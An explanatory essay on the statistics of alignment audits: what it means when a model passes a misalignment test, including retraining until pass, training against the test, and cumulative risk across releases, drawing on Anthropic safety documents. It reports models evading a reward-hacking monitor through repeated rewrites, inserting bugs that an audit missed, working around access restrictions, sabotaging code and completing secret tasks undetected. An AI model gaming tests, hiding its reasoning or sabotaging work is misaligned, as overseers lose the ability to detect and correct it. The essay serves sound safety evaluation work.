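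With only ten models, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 40% to 89%. If 20% of runs were faulty, a model that passes would have a chance of between about 3% and 13% of having the fault. These figures would apply only to faults as easy to find as the planted ones.

The most recent exercise shows how much the detection rate can depend on the type of fault. Anthropic trained a model to start putting bugs into code only once it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file, and the alignment audit missed this behaviour. If an audit never detects a certain type of fault, passing the audit does not make that fault any less likely. Anthropic reports that other safeguards would have helped, because its monitoring of models in use detected the behaviour and its training monitors flagged the data that produced it.

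Natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones. In a later account of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that it is still hard to reliably identify the most concerning behaviours before release.

### Retraining until a model passes

Suppose the company discards any model that fails the test and trains another with a new seed until one passes. Since 82% of runs pass, this takes 1.2 runs on average. If f and s are known and the runs are independent, the model that passes is a random draw from all the models that would pass, so the probability that it has the fault is still 2.4%, however many runs it took.

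Retraining until a model passes an alignment test does not make the pass less trustworthy. The 2025 blog post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which only 10% of models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intended, and the test is right for 90% of models. Of 1,000 models, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned ones pass, so a developer who retrains until one passes has a 50% chance of an aligned model, however many runs that takes. If the developer instead rewards the model during training for passing, the chance could stay near 10%, because a misaligned model may need only a small change to pass.

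The post compares the two approaches to looking for a French speaker. If someone asks strangers to translate a French sentence, those who succeed will mostly be people who know French. But if the searcher first puts up a poster with the sentence and offers a prize, they will also include people who looked up the answer.

#### What earlier failures reveal

The risk stays at 2.4% only if the company already knows the share of faulty runs. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to that post, objects that attempts by the same people with similar methods are not independent evidence. Each failure should raise the estimate of how often the procedure goes wrong.

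Suppose there is an 80% chance that the procedure produces faults in 10% of runs, and a 20% chance that it produces them in 60%. The average is still 20%. With the 90% test, the results are:

| Failed runs before one passes | Estimated fault rate before the next run | Probability that the passing model is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 40% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 55% | 10.9% |

When two models fail testing and a retrained third passes, the failures show that the training procedure probably produces faults often. Retraining did not make the third model worse, but a company that reports only the final pass leaves out important evidence. It should also state how many models it discarded and why.

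#### When the test influences the training

The most serious problem arises when the developer also uses the test to shape the model. The developer might adjust the data after each failure until the model passes, or choose the candidate with the highest safety score, which will look safer than it is. Faulty models that pass the test then become more common among the candidates. If the test catches 50% of faulty models instead of 90%, the chance that a passing model is faulty rises from 2.4% to 11%. If the test catches none of them, the chance is back at 20%.

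Anthropic tested how repeated attempts weaken detection by its training monitors. It took examples of reward hacking that a monitor reliably caught and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to be harder to detect. After one attempt, the monitor still flagged every example often enough for it to count as a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model brought about 40% of the examples below that threshold. Anthropic considers the 50-attempt condition unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against this monitor.

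Retesting a model can also make a pass less informative. Suppose each test of a faulty model has an independent 10% chance of missing the fault. A developer who allows three tries and accepts any pass will let through 27% of faulty models (1 − 0.9³), so the risk that a passing model is faulty is 6.3%. Requiring a pass on two tests that miss faults independently would lower that risk to 0.2%, but two tests often miss the same faults.

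Anthropic tries to avoid these problems by separating its tests from its training. When an audit or monitor finds a problem, staff build a simpler test to develop a fix, and train the model on a third kind of data. The audit still influences training, because staff act on its findings, but the model never gets a reward for passing it.

This separation has not been perfect. A technical error let the programs that calculate rewards read the model's private reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. This could have taught the model to hide information from people who read its reasoning, though Anthropic does not know whether it had a significant effect.

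Using a test in training can still be worthwhile if it prevents enough faults. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* shows that the result depends on two quantities:

odds of a fault after passing = odds before the test × (share of faulty models that pass / share of sound models that pass).

If training on the test reduces faulty runs from 20% to 5% but also lowers the share of faults the test catches from 90% to about 45%, a run that passes has a 2.8% chance of being faulty, slightly higher than before. If training reduces faulty runs to 2% with the same loss in detection, the chance is 1.1%. A developer can't know which case applies without a separate test that did not influence training.

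### The risk over many releases

A small risk per release adds up. If twelve releases are independent and each has a 2.4% chance of a hidden fault, the chance of at least one faulty release is

1 − (1 − 0.0244)¹² ≈ 26%.

If 20% of runs are faulty and the test catches half of the faulty models, the company has a 76% chance of releasing at least one faulty model over twelve releases. To keep that chance below 5%, it would need a risk of at most 0.43% per release, which means the test would have to catch about 98.3% of faulty models.

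Releases of one developer's models are rarely independent. If each of twelve releases has a 2.4% risk of being faulty, the chance that at least one is faulty is at most 12 times that, or about 29%, however the releases depend on each other. If either all twelve are faulty or none are, the chance is 2.4%, but any fault would then affect every release.

Faults in successive releases are probably not independent, so a test that misses a fault in one release may miss the same fault in the next. The error that exposed the private reasoning of Mythos Preview also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic trains new models partly on text from older ones, and notes that training on a model's outputs often passes on its tendencies.

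### Warnings need less evidence than assurances

If a hazard appears in one of ten training runs, the developer has good reason to warn that the training procedure can produce it. The 95% interval for the hazard's frequency is wide, from 2% to 40%, but the warning does not depend on the exact frequency. It is correct as long as the hazard in that one run was not measurement noise.

A safeguard that worked in nine of ten runs has the same interval for its failure rate. But an assurance that the safeguard works is a claim about every run, so the one failure counts against it. Even ten successes out of ten would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

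A false assurance can also do more harm than an unnecessary warning, because it can expose every user to a faulty model at once, while the warning may lead to extra tests or a delayed release. Developers can therefore reasonably act on a hazard before they know how common it is, but ask for much stronger evidence before they rely on a safeguard.

Neither result shows whether a particular checkpoint is safe. If the hazard is easy to test for, the developer can check the model directly. Sometimes the evidence of a hazard comes from finished models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of experiments in which leading models sabotaged code and assisted fraud. Such cases can justify a warning about those models without an estimate of how often training produces models that behave this way.

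### Do laboratory rates apply to production training?

A 20% fault rate in laboratory runs may be a poor guide to how likely a commercial model is to have the fault. Laboratory studies often use small models, one type of task and a reward with a known flaw. Commercial developers use many types of tasks, and they can monitor a run and repair it before it finishes. Anthropic reports that it checks tasks for flaws before training and has fixed many problems this way, although it still trained on some flawed tasks.

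The production rate could also be higher than the laboratory rate. A more capable model may find flaws in the reward that a small one cannot, or hide its behaviour better. In the table of faulty runs and test quality, if a test catches 90% of faulty models, the chance that a model which passes is faulty is 0.2% when 2% of runs are faulty and 9.1% when 50% are. A developer who doesn't know the production rate should report the risk across a range of plausible rates.

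The objection also weakens reassuring laboratory results. Anthropic says that small changes to its production training did not readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment in experiments with Claude Sonnet 4. It adds that Mythos Preview is much more capable, which significantly limits Anthropic's confidence that the finding applies to that model. A hazard found in the laboratory can still justify testing the production model, but the test is needed even when laboratory results are reassuring.

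### What developers' safety documents report

Three Anthropic documents from 2026, which cover different models, show how a developer uses this kind of evidence. The methods they describe mainly test versions of a model from one development process, not the results of repeated runs.

The September card for Mythos 5.1 states that its evaluations use the final checkpoint unless otherwise specified. This is the right choice for claims about the model people will use.

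In the June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says it generally tests several snapshots and considers both the release candidates and trends during training. The snapshots do not count as additional runs. Some of the biology tests used an earlier version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic did not directly compare this version's performance with the final model's, but expected the two to have similar dangerous capabilities. It could check this by giving both versions the same tests, without another training run.

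The April risk report goes further and argues that Anthropic's development process "tends to produce" models without dangerous, coherent goals of their own. Its evidence is that earlier models showed no warning signs after release, and that Anthropic believes they could not have reliably hidden such goals.

This is a claim about frequency, but the earlier models are not repeated runs of one procedure. They differ in size, data and training methods, and they share some errors. Even ten fault-free models from independent runs of one procedure would be too few to provide assurance. Anthropic gives the argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a larger increase in capability than previous releases.

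| Claim in the April report | Type of claim | Would repeated runs help? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview has no dangerous, coherent goals | Checkpoint | Only to estimate the risk before testing. The main need is tests that are known to catch such goals. |
| The development process tends to produce models without such goals | Frequency | Yes, with the process unchanged |
| Small changes to production training do not readily cause subtle misalignment | Frequency | Yes, with several runs for each change |
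| Some late changes to training were among the most effective | Effect of a method | Yes, with and without the changes |

The last claim is about reckless behaviour during difficult tasks, such as working around access restrictions. All the severe incidents that Anthropic observed involved earlier versions of Mythos Preview, which predated some of the most effective changes. The timing suggests the changes helped, but the later versions had also trained for longer, and the comparison covers only one model's development.

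Anthropic's August risk report also uses the argument from earlier models, according to the summary *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. The summary calls the assumption that models are bad at hiding misbehaviour the report's most important claim, because many other claims treat a lack of warning signs as evidence of safety. In the Bayesian example, this assumption concerns s, the share of faults that would be detected.

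Results from a later model give some reason to doubt that s will stay high. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing secret tasks without detection. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The company had also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

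Developers can rarely afford to repeat full training runs of such models. But the April report already states that a safety assessment does not automatically carry over to a new run. Because alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning, Anthropic expects to redo its analysis for new training runs that could change the result.

Developers could, without any extra training runs, state in their safety documents how many candidate models they discarded, which tests influenced training, and how many planted faults of each type their final tests caught. Readers could then judge how much to lower their estimate of the risk when a single model passes.
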